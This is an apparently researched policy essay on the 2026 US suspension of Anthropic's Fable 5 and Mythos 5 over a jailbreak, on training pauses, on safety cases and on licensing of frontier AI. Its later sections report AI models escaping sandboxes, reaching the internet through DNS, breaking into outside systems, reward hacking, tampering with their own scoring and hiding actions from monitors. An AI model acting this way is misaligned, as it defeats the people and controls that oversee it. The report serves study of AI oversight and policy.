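The government had reason to worry about even a small gap in Fable 5's safeguards, because those safeguards were all that kept the public from Mythos 5's abilities. An older model might find the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5, but it had no comparable hacking ability for its safeguards to block. On 12 June, officials could not be sure whether someone could extend the Amazon technique. Sacks claimed that the technique made a cyber weapon operable. Mayer Brown, a law firm otherwise sceptical of the order, thinks the public record gave the government a factual basis for fearing use by foreign military intelligence. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* mentions anonymous claims that officials feared a China-linked group might gain access, but treats them as unconfirmed.

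Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* defends the order as cautious because it stops the possible export first and leaves the technical merits to be settled later. This argument is stronger because the government could end a mistaken suspension within days, whereas attackers who used Fable 5 to build a working exploit would still have it after Anthropic repaired the safeguards. Under the earlier threshold formula, even a fairly small probability of serious misuse could justify a short suspension.

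Anthropic replied that the finding was narrow and that other public models had the same abilities. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 all identified the vulnerabilities in the Amazon report. Every model it tested, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. Before the launch, Anthropic, the US and British governments and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to defeat the safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of harmful abilities. Anthropic warned that if a narrow jailbreak justified a recall, all frontier developers would essentially have to stop releasing new models.

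If these results are right, the Amazon technique gave attackers almost nothing they could not already get elsewhere. But the results come from the company that wanted the order lifted, and they do not rule out a more serious jailbreak. The thousands of hours of earlier testing that found no such jailbreak are better evidence against one, though they cannot prove that none exists.

The order's scope is harder to defend. The researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use. Allied countries lost some of their cyber capability as a result, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

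The government also reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar hacking abilities. Some observers suspected it was singling Anthropic out. The Pentagon had declared the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year after a dispute over military use of its models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly welcomed the June order. His reaction doesn't establish why Lutnick acted, but published reasons would have made the order easier to distinguish from a reprisal.

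### A licence requirement sent by private letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. The department normally publishes such rules, but it can instead use an "is informed" letter to privately notify one company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. The requirement applies immediately, without public comment or a hearing.

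Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that Commerce has used these letters fairly regularly to restrict semiconductor exports to particular Chinese customers. The June letter was unprecedented in breadth because it covered every foreign national. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

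Lutnick imposed a licence requirement, but it worked as a halt order. Anthropic was already selling one of the models to the public and could not separate its American users from the rest, so nobody could use either model until Anthropic had permission to continue.

According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick cited a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on exports that might reach military intelligence services in certain countries, including China and Russia. He used these provisions to restrict access for people from every country. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that he did not identify the military-intelligence uses the models would assist.

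It was also unclear whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Toronto sends Fable 5 a question, the model typically runs on a server in the United States, and only the answer crosses the border. The user never receives the weights. Commerce had treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control in advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests its members thought the existing law did not cover it.

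Rozenshtein nonetheless found the government's legal position plausible. The regulations cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as instructions for building hacking tools. The essay in the *Harvard Law Review* objects that Lutnick restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers. It also considers a theory based on distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on many of another model's answers. A foreign laboratory might obtain some of Fable 5's abilities this way, but the regulations do not treat potential access to a technology as its release.

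In *The Fable Fiasco*, the R Street Institute, a think tank, called the directive the mandatory preclearance that Trump had disclaimed in his executive order ten days earlier. The directive was formally compatible with the order because Lutnick relied on a different law. That distinction did little to reassure developers, who had just learned that the government could stop a release without using the new framework.

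Jeffrey Kessler, who heads Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review of the decision and that none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported. His claim that none was required is open to dispute for one of the two legal grounds, because the section on emerging technologies provides for several agencies to identify those technologies together.

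### What a court could have reviewed

People who challenge a federal agency usually rely on the Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to consult the public on many rules and lets courts suspend an agency's action or strike it down as arbitrary or unlawful. Congress exempted export controls from most of these provisions. Justia's *50 U.S.C. § 4821* (2024) exempts functions exercised under the export-control provisions from sections 551, 553 to 559 and 701 to 706 of title 5, the last of which are the act's rules on judicial review. The exceptions concern civil penalties and foreign boycotts, so a company could expect a formal hearing if Commerce fined it for disobeying an order, but not before it had to obey the order.

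Despite the exemption, a company can still argue in court that an order violates the Constitution, for instance by restricting protected speech, or that the agency had no power to issue it. The second argument is difficult to win because the Supreme Court, in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), limited it to cases where an agency acts entirely beyond its powers and against a specific prohibition. A developer would therefore find it easier to argue that access to a model is not an export than that Commerce misjudged the evidence.

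The usual remedy within the department is an appeal to the Under Secretary, a post held by Kessler. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Appeals and Judicial Review*, a company has 45 days to appeal. The Under Secretary must give written reasons for the decision but can refuse an oral hearing. The only deadline for deciding is "a reasonable time", and the order stays in force unless the Under Secretary suspends it. In this case, Kessler would have been reviewing an order signed by his own superior. If a case reached a judge, the government could submit classified evidence without showing it to the company.

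An appeal is available, so the Cato Institute goes slightly too far in claiming that there is none, but the appeal is neither independent nor necessarily quick. Anthropic would have had until 27 July to file, almost four weeks after the order ended.

On 23 June, Legion LegalTech, a customer of Anthropic and a legal technology company with employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to cancel the order, arguing, among other things, that it lacked statutory authority. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the law firm that represented it. The court therefore did not decide whether Commerce could issue a similar order again.

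### New evidence or a bargain

Before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers and blocks those that look harmful. Anthropic reported that the classifier stopped the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Fable 5 now passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8. The new classifier is stricter, so it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging work. Fable 5 therefore returned slightly less useful than before, although Anthropic promised to refine the classifier.

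The company also made promises. Lutnick lifted the restrictions after it agreed to look for and address security risks, to cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models, and to report malicious activity, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic announced four broader commitments of its own:

- It would give government testers early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards and help from its own staff.
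- It would tell officials quickly about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It would provide staff and a significant amount of computing power for joint research.
- It would work towards a voluntary security standard for all frontier developers.

Lutnick cited an evaluation of the risks "now presented" by the models to explain the withdrawal. He wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials.

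New evidence about the original finding probably did not decide the outcome. Anthropic said on the first day that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, yet Fable 5 remained unavailable for more than two weeks. Anthropic's later tests covered more models, but in his reported statements Lutnick did not accept that the alarm had been exaggerated.

The repair explains more of the decision to lift the restrictions. Ghaffary and Eastland, in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*, report that the key was to calm White House officials' fears that malicious users could get around the safeguards. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that US officials had told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. This was close to a lifting condition, but nobody outside the talks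 knew what would satisfy it. The sequence of releases also fits this explanation. Mythos 5 went first to organisations the government had approved, for which a public jailbreak hardly mattered, and the public model followed once it had a new classifier.

But fixing Fable 5 did not require promises about future models. Anthropic seems to have made those promises as part of a bargain, since it was losing business every day and the government could wait. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* reports that four days before the withdrawal, Lutnick was already citing a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases". Personal relations may have mattered too. People familiar with the talks told Wingrove and Metz that Dario Amodei's hands-off role had reduced friction.

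The most likely explanation is that the new classifier gave officials a technical reason to lift the order, while bargaining settled what else Anthropic had to promise. There is little sign that the government concluded it had made a mistake. The promises are not necessarily improper, since early access for government testers might prevent a similar dispute. But a government that can obtain unrelated concessions by keeping an order in force has a reason to delay the release of a model it already considers safe.

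Commerce did not explain what its evaluation had found, or whether it had tested rival models for the same weakness. Nobody outside the talks can tell whether the classifier alone would have been enough, or how much officials worried about foreign competitors gaining ground. The Next Web attributes the idea that they had this motive to outside analysis. Anthropic reports that researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that was true of the old safeguards, it is hard to see why a worldwide shutdown was justified, unless Lutnick was applying a much stricter standard.

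### Why these models were easy to restore

Once the government lifted the order, Anthropic needed about a day to bring Fable 5 back. The weights had stayed on its servers, and its staff had kept working. A developer whose training run was halted would still have to finish training the model.

The inquiry was also unusually simple. Testers had a complete model, a report of a specific flaw and several rival models for comparison, and they could measure how often the repair worked. If officials instead feared that an unfinished model might become dangerous, its developer would have no observed flaw to repair, and so could not show that a repair worked 99 per cent of the time.

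Those pressing for the order to end included customers, allied countries and a company that had just filed for a stock market listing. Anthropic said it had made Fable 5 available to hundreds of millions of people. An unfinished model has no users, so fewer people would notice a training halt or demand its review. The eighteen days in June are therefore a poor guide to how long a training halt would last.

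The June letter would also be poorly suited to stopping training, because a company that trains a model in an American data centre is not exporting it. Commerce could try to bar foreign employees from handling the weights, which Rozenshtein considers the clearest fit for export law. That might seriously slow a laboratory with many foreign researchers, but it would not formally stop the run. He also notes that it could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem. The June order had this flaw for its first two weeks, until the partial exemption.

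The case shows that the government can force a developer to withdraw a model within hours, without new legislation, and can lift such an order in less than three weeks when it wants to. The order set no deadline for Lutnick to reconsider it.

### What remained after 30 June

Lutnick reserved the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments, so the company's later models were subject to an understanding that did not exist when it released Fable 5. Mythos 5 also remained restricted in practice, because Anthropic was still coordinating with the government over which other Glasswing partners could have it, even though no licence was required after 30 June.

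Greenberg Traurig advised customers to find every internal tool that relied on the two models, check which of their users were foreign nationals, and prepare similar controls for other frontier models. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers described the American power to cut off access as a "kill switch" and a reason for the European Union to secure its own AI. That reason remained after Washington withdrew the order, because it could use the power again.

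The order also affected OpenAI, though OpenAI had not received one itself. On 26 June, at the administration's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners and postponed wider access, a delay it expected to last a few weeks. OpenAI said it had told the government about the partners' participation, while Wingrove and Metz describe the government as having approved them. If their description is right, officials were in effect deciding who could use the model.

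Gold reports in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* that OpenAI did not want this kind of access process to become the long-term default. OpenAI's release was still restricted when Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Because the government had only made a request, OpenAI had no order to appeal.

Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. In Anthropic's proposal, a jailbreak scores higher if it gives users more ability than existing tools do, works for many kinds of attack, takes little effort to turn into an attack, and is easy to find. On Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first criterion. An agreed scale could give the government a threshold for acting and developers a standard for getting an order lifted. However, the companies writing the scale would also have to meet it, and Commerce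 has no duty to use it.

The Cato Institute reports that Emil Michael, vice chair of the White House's Super Intelligence Task Force, later said the government would likely impose such controls again on a company that did not "cooperate". If the controls depended on a model's abilities, a developer could test for those before release, but it can't know in advance what officials will count as refusing to cooperate.

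## Training pauses by OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

The June order switched off two finished models but did not restrict training. Most of the evidence about stopping and restarting training comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which held back some of their frontier work in the second half of 2026. No government ordered these pauses. In each case, the company chose the test for restarting and decided whether it had passed.

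| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length | Test for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face breach, and signs that a new model, Astra, had dangerous hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, but until 28 August for the largest run | New security, monitoring and alignment requirements |
| OpenAI, September | A model in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and internal use of the most capable models | 11 days | Confidence in additional safeguards |
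| Anthropic, August | Models broke into outside systems during tests | Higher-risk training environments and cyber evaluations | Several weeks, longer for some environments | A working monitor, or manual review |
| Anthropic, November | No incident | The start of training for the next model | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | Better security and alignment |

### OpenAI's two pauses

On 20 July OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised its research systems. It shut down a service that its training relied on to run programs in isolated containers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company also suspended research jobs in which frontier models could run code or use internet tools. Engineers then checked each job before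 letting it resume, and moved safety research to the more secure systems first.

OpenAI's 2026 pause covered only reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. OpenAI's *Pacing our model development* stated that other research, training and customer products continued. The pause was narrower than the title of Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) suggests. The company announced it on 18 August, after it had ended.

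OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold for longer while it used smaller runs to check the models' behavior and test the new safeguards. It required stronger barriers around any program that executes code written by a model, and a monitor that inspects the model's internal activity at every word fragment it produces. If the monitor raises its most serious alert and staff cannot show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm, they are expected to pause the job. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the large run restarted on 28 August, while some smaller experimental runs stayed on hold.

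The company also cited evidence that Astra itself behaved better. Testers gave models the hardest tasks from the hacking evaluation that had led to the July breach, and placed security systems nearby that a model could attack instead of solving its task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, tried to attack them in 56 per cent of tests when its usual safeguards were off, while Astra never did. The post does not give the number of tests. By the 3/n rule used earlier for recombinant DNA, no attempts in 100 tests would still allow a true rate of up to about 3 per cent, which could mean hundreds of attempts over the many thousands of tasks in a training run.

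OpenAI stopped training again on 20 September, 23 days after it had restarted the large run. Its isolation of models in training still had a gap, a configuration error that one model exploited to contact an outside chatbot through DNS, the system computers use to look up internet addresses. The Insider's *OpenAI внедрила систему Control Room, которая за 35 секунд останавливает ИИ-модель* reports that a second model, part of the new monitoring, caught it.

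Outsiders saw the cause differently at the time. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* linked the pause to incidents over the summer, which OpenAI had disclosed a few hours before announcing the pause. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* reported that OpenAI would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards, and expected to need more pauses as the technology developed.

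OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents used previously unknown software flaws to escape from sandboxes (sealed computing environments), move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired the flaws. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that the company also barred internet access for frontier training.

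A halt can therefore produce useful evidence if someone uses the time to attack the safeguards. One of the flaws was in Brotli, a compression tool used in much popular web software, so the exercise also helped people outside the company. According to The Tribune, OpenAI found no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors noticing. That finding does not rule out difficult routes or ones the monitors would detect, so it is less reassuring than a sealed system would have been.

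OpenAI disclosed the restart on 23 October, more than three weeks after it happened. A day earlier, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had reported weaknesses they found in a pilot review of OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told the two organisations it had since patched every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that they had not verified the repairs.

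In late September OpenAI also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to Astra, after it did worse on safety tests. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) attributes this to the *Wall Street Journal* and mentions no condition for reversing the decision. OpenAI had called Astra its most aligned model to date at the start of the month, but the improvement evidently did not carry over to the next version. Although the case concerns a release, it also matters for training, because one model passing a restart test may be weak evidence that its successor would pass.

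### What Anthropic stopped and what it resumed

Anthropic had discarded three days of training in February, during reinforcement learning on a model called Mythos Preview. According to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), staff noticed the model addressing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned, and adding excessive caveats to earn a reward meant for honesty. Both were signs of reward hacking, in which a model finds ways to score well without doing the task properly. Staff changed the tasks and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the model had learned these habits.

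In April the company froze all changes to its reinforcement learning environments, the simulated tasks its models train on, for about a month. It flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments as faulty and reinstated each only after repairing it. Some reviewers still dismissed genuine warnings as false positives, so a few faulty environments stayed in use longer than they should have.

Anthropic later tested what this work might have prevented. It deliberately trained a model on 80 environments where earlier models had cheated or could have cheated. In simulations, the new model tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not misbehave as much. This is a rare attempt to observe what would have happened without a precaution, and regulators could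 ask for similar experiments during a halt. The experiment was possible because the danger came from a known fault in the training tasks that researchers could reproduce.

The August pauses followed Anthropic's discovery that its models had broken into outside organisations' systems during tests. The company stopped external cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly stopped internal ones, and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Before restarting, it built a classifier that blocks escape attempts before the command runs and alerts a person. It also required outside testers to seal their sandboxes and to let the model try to escape under supervision before testing began. Testers also had to watch each test as it ran.

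By 31 August, both kinds of evaluation and most reinforcement learning had resumed. The remaining environments still needed manual review or an improved classifier. A government could lift a halt order in the same way, releasing the parts that pass and holding the rest, provided the order listed them separately.

Anthropic's record of finding its own problems is less encouraging. According to a letter published by the office of Rep. Casar, a Texas Democrat, the earliest breach, in April, went undetected for roughly three months. Anthropic began to check its records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that it had no warning from its pre-release audits of misalignment this severe. It would probably have continued training if OpenAI had not disclosed its failure first.

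The November delay was different, because no incident prompted it. Dario Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had moved the start of its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that the company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. Smaller research projects continue. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and is moving more than 100 others.

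### What a safety case for training would contain

These restarts depended on staff deciding that enough had changed, and outsiders saw only a summary of their reasons. A safety case would set out those reasons in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) draws on the long use of safety cases in other safety-critical industries. Its definition concerns deployment, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers should also be able to justify development, including training and fine-tuning.

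OpenAI has adopted part of this idea. By November it had introduced Control Room, a system that gives every research job an identifier. The software running a model must request permission from Control Room before the model produces an answer. Any job in which the model acts as an agent needs an approved safety case, so the arrangement resembles an internal licence. Staff can stop a job within 35 seconds, and the models also stop if Control Room fails.

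A useful safety case for a training run would need at least:

- a precise claim, naming the run, the tools the model can use and the point in training at which the approval ends;
- a list of hazards, such as escape, theft of the weights and the model learning to deceive its trainers;
- an argument for why each hazard is unlikely, with the test results behind it, including the failures;
- results that would cancel the approval, such as a successful escape or a sharp rise in hacking ability.

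*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several arguments a developer could make that a model is safe. The simplest is that the model is incapable of causing a catastrophe. Once that is no longer credible, the developer can argue that its controls would contain the model, or that the model is trustworthy enough not to cause harm. OpenAI could no longer argue that Astra was incapable, because it had placed the model at its highest level of hacking ability. It used the other two arguments, citing its monitors and the clean result in the bait test.

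An argument from controls depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose a run includes a million tasks, the model tries to escape in one of every thousand, the sandbox fails in 1 per cent of attempts and the monitor misses 1 per cent of escapes. The expected number of unnoticed escapes is

1,000,000 × 0.001 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.1.

If the flaw that lets the model escape the sandbox also lets it hide from the monitor half the time, the last factor becomes 0.5 and the expected number rises to 5. This second case deserves attention because METR and Redwood found a weakness that would have hidden hundreds of actions. A reviewer should therefore ask for the sandbox and monitor to be tested together.

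Training also changes the model while the safety case is in force. Tests of today's checkpoint are weak evidence about the model a month later, so a safety case based on them has to expire and be redone often enough to catch new abilities. On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that developers agree on a common ceiling for capability and on what they must demonstrate before exceeding it. One measure he suggested is how well a model predicts text, but Exame points out that each company tests on different data and that later training can make a model more capable without changing its score. Pachocki favours a combination of measures.

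The Insider's account does not identify who approves safety cases at OpenAI. A company that reviews its own safety cases may accept weaker evidence when a delay becomes expensive.

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed the company to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found conditions for halting development in all three company policies it compared. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its commitment to pause. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

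Anthropic's main reason was competition. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that stopping would not help anyone if rivals kept racing ahead. On this view, a careful developer that pauses alone loses influence and lets the least careful developers set the pace. Anthropic now publishes a *Frontier Safety Roadmap* with public goals for security, safeguards, alignment and policy.

Chris Painter of METR told the same magazine that, without fixed thresholds, danger might build up gradually without ever setting off an alarm. The new policy also makes an exemption for close competition, but a developer without a lead is under the most pressure to take risks, so that is when the old pledge would have been most useful. Anthropic later offered to slow down if every rival did the same, which Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical commentary, calls "a pledge that never has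 to be kept".

Kaplan's argument has some merit, because a pledge that a company would break under pressure protects nobody. Anthropic also paused training twice in the months after it dropped the pledge. But nobody could have required those pauses, and outsiders can't tell whether they were long enough. OpenAI's rule on safety cases has the same weakness, since the company can change it as easily as Anthropic changed its policy.

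### Do short pauses show that training halts are reversible?

The pauses are fairly good evidence that developers can stop and resume frontier training without technical harm. Anthropic resumed training from a checkpoint after discarding three days of work, and OpenAI restarted its largest planned run after weeks on hold. Neither company reported losing a model because of a pause, and both kept selling their products. However, the pauses don't show that the cost of a six-month halt imposed by a government would rise only in proportion to its length.

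Idle processors cost the same every day of a pause, but few engineers resign and few customers rebuild their products because of a two-week interruption. Many might do so after several months. The companies also continued other research during their pauses, which a broad halt order could prevent.

OpenAI said its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research" but gave no total. The only precise figure it gave is that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed for the model activity it covers, and this extra computing is still needed after the restart. Anthropic gave no figure for the cost of its August pauses. Without such figures, outsiders can tell that training resumed but not how far each company fell behind its plans.

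The loss of competitive position may be the most lasting effect of the pauses. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei calls the delay very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would use up half of a three-month lead. According to Tech Trenches, he had also written in October that holding back Mythos from February to June probably erased much of Anthropic's lead of several months. Rivals did not wait for OpenAI either. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, two days into OpenAI's second pause.

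Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 per cent on the day Amodei announced the delay. Tech Trenches cautions that the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the essay, because index funds had to buy the stock that day.

It was also unusually clear what would end most of these pauses, because the companies had specific faults to fix. OpenAI had to correct a configuration error, and Anthropic had to seal its sandboxes and fix faulty training tasks. A halt imposed before any incident would have no such fault to fix, as the Fable 5 case suggested. The companies could also choose which work to stop, and they had no reason to choose a pause they would not be able to end.

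The companies decided for themselves when to restart, so the short duration is hard to interpret. A developer bears nearly all the cost of a false alarm but only part of the harm from a missed threat. If the total harm would be 99 times the cost of a halt and the developer would bear a tenth of it, the probability of harm at which stopping is in the developer's interest rises from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. The official who renews an emergency out of habit has the opposite incentive. OpenAI may have restarted after 11 days because it had made its systems safe, or because waiting longer was too expensive. The published evidence partly supports the first explanation, because OpenAI found and repaired serious flaws, but nobody independent confirmed that the repairs were sufficient.

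Anthropic's November delay comes closest to a halt before harm. It is longer, and it responded to a forecast rather than an incident. But the company postponed a run that had not begun, so there was no partly trained model to go out of date during the delay. Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside the company had seen the original start date. However, Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in its October stock market filing, where a false statement would carry legal risk.

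Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, welcomes Amodei's essay as a step in the right direction but argues that making the risks very small would take many years of slower development, probably under an international agreement. If he is right, pauses of a few weeks show almost nothing about the kind of halt needed. Anthropic could still make its January decision more informative by publishing the restart standard beforehand and letting an outside evaluator judge whether the company has met it.

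## Licences that were withdrawn and licences that lasted

Anthropic will decide for itself in January whether to start training its next model. Under a licensing law, it would first need an authority's approval. A halt order is based on a finding about a particular developer or model, and someone can later check that finding. A licence requirement applies to every developer from the start without any such finding, so if a harmless project never goes ahead, there may be no decision to re-examine.

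### Why wrongful refusals are hard to see

Suppose a regulator receives 100 applications to train models over several years, and five of the models would be dangerous. Its test catches four of the five but wrongly fails 20 per cent of the 95 safe ones. The regulator refuses 23 applications, 19 of them by mistake, and approves 77, including one dangerous model. After that model causes harm, the regulator adopts a stricter test that would have caught all five but fails 40 per cent of the safe ones. It would now refuse 38 safe models from the same set of applications.

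The public would see disasters fall from one to none, but not that mistaken refusals had doubled. The stricter test might still be better. By the earlier threshold formula, preventing one disaster justifies 19 more false alarms if a missed threat does more than 19 times as much harm as a false alarm. But the regulator cannot check this against experience, because the refused models never run. It also never hears from developers who expected a refusal and did not apply.

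Licence holders can become another obstacle to reform. A company that has spent years qualifying for a licence has a reason to oppose letting rivals in without one. Some owners of New York taxi medallions had paid more than $1 million for one, and the medallions lost most of their value once ride-hailing companies could compete without them. An AI developer with a licence may therefore want the licensing regime to continue, unlike a developer under a halt order, which wants the order to end.

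### The argument for licensing training

Anderljung and colleagues made a case for licensing in *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), before any of the incidents described so far. They suggested it might become warranted, as in other high-risk industries, if models began to pose risks to public safety above a high threshold of severity. A government could license deployment, development or both. They thought a deployment licence alone might be inadequate, because someone could steal or leak a model before its release. A development licence could require protection against theft and a risk assessment before each new training run.

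Events since then have strengthened the argument for regulating development. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face were still being tested, so a licence that applied only at release would have come too late.

Licensing also eases the shortage of evidence that a halt leaves, because applicants have to supply evidence and usually know far more about the model than the government does. If the harm from a missed threat is irreversible, it makes sense to ask for that evidence before training begins, and a well-designed licence would in effect do this by requiring a safety case. It would also bind every domestic developer at once, which addresses Anthropic's complaint that a careful company falls behind if it pauses alone.

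### Expertise and incumbents

This argument assumes that a regulator can tell good evidence from bad. AI companies employ most of the people who know how to train frontier models, and pay them far more than a government could. An agency without its own experts might approve an application because it was well presented, or refuse anything unfamiliar. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) recommends that governments begin with broad principles and close supervision, urgently build regulators' capacity, and move towards detailed rules later. This would reduce the risk of writing the wrong test into law, but it would give officials more discretion while they are still learning.

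The other main objection is that licensing protects established companies. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often seek regulation because it keeps competitors out. Critics accused Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, of a similar motive after he proposed at a Senate hearing in May 2023 that an agency license the most capable models. A licence that costs $50 million in staff time and delay would take 0.25 per cent of the annual revenue of a company that earns $20 billion, but a quarter of the funds of a start-up that has raised $200 million.

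Supporters can reply that a high computing threshold exempts nearly all start-ups, and that a company able to pay for a frontier run can afford to apply for a licence. This is a good answer for the first few years, but it gets weaker if computing becomes cheaper and the threshold stays the same, because many more companies would then need a licence.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The United States briefly had a licence requirement aimed at frontier models, though it covered exports rather than training. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before it left office. According to its Federal Register abstract, the rule expanded controls on advanced chips and added a control on the weights of certain closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. The weights control applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A company could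 still train such a model in the United States without permission, but it needed a licence to send the weights to most other countries.

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* notes that the threshold was adjustable. The rule exempted closed models less powerful than the best model with published weights, since controlling them would achieve little once anyone could download something better. The restriction would therefore have loosened as open models improved, without anyone having to apply for a change. Few of the other measures examined so far had anything this close to a condition for lifting them.

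Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but on 13 May the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the rule. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said the requirements would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, had opposed the rule from the start, according to Nextgov/FCW's *Commerce rescinds Biden-era AI export controls* (2025).

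The announcement did not repeal the rule, which was still in the Code of Federal Regulations a year later. In *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that Commerce had told its staff not to enforce the rule but had taken none of the steps needed to rescind it. Of the press release's two published versions, one described the rescission as "announced" and the other as "initiated". GAO concluded that the decision not to enforce was itself a rule, which Commerce should have submitted to Congress before it took effect.

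Exporters therefore had to decide whether to rely on a press release. The law firm Pillsbury warned that they could face some legal risk for shipments made in the meantime, because the government has five years to bring a case under the export law. A later administration might interpret the press release differently.

Commerce rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026, eighteen months after announcing its withdrawal. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that this removed the control on model weights but kept some provisions, including a licence exception for chip manufacturing. The rule had been legally in effect for 22 months, but Commerce had never enforced it.

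### New evidence or a new administration

The change of administration explains the withdrawal better than new evidence does. Companies had not yet had to comply, so there was no record of the rule's effects. Commerce said the rule was burdensome and harmed diplomacy, as critics had predicted when it came out. It did not claim to have found that exporting chips or weights was safer than the previous administration had believed. Still, protests from allied governments were some evidence of the diplomatic harm.

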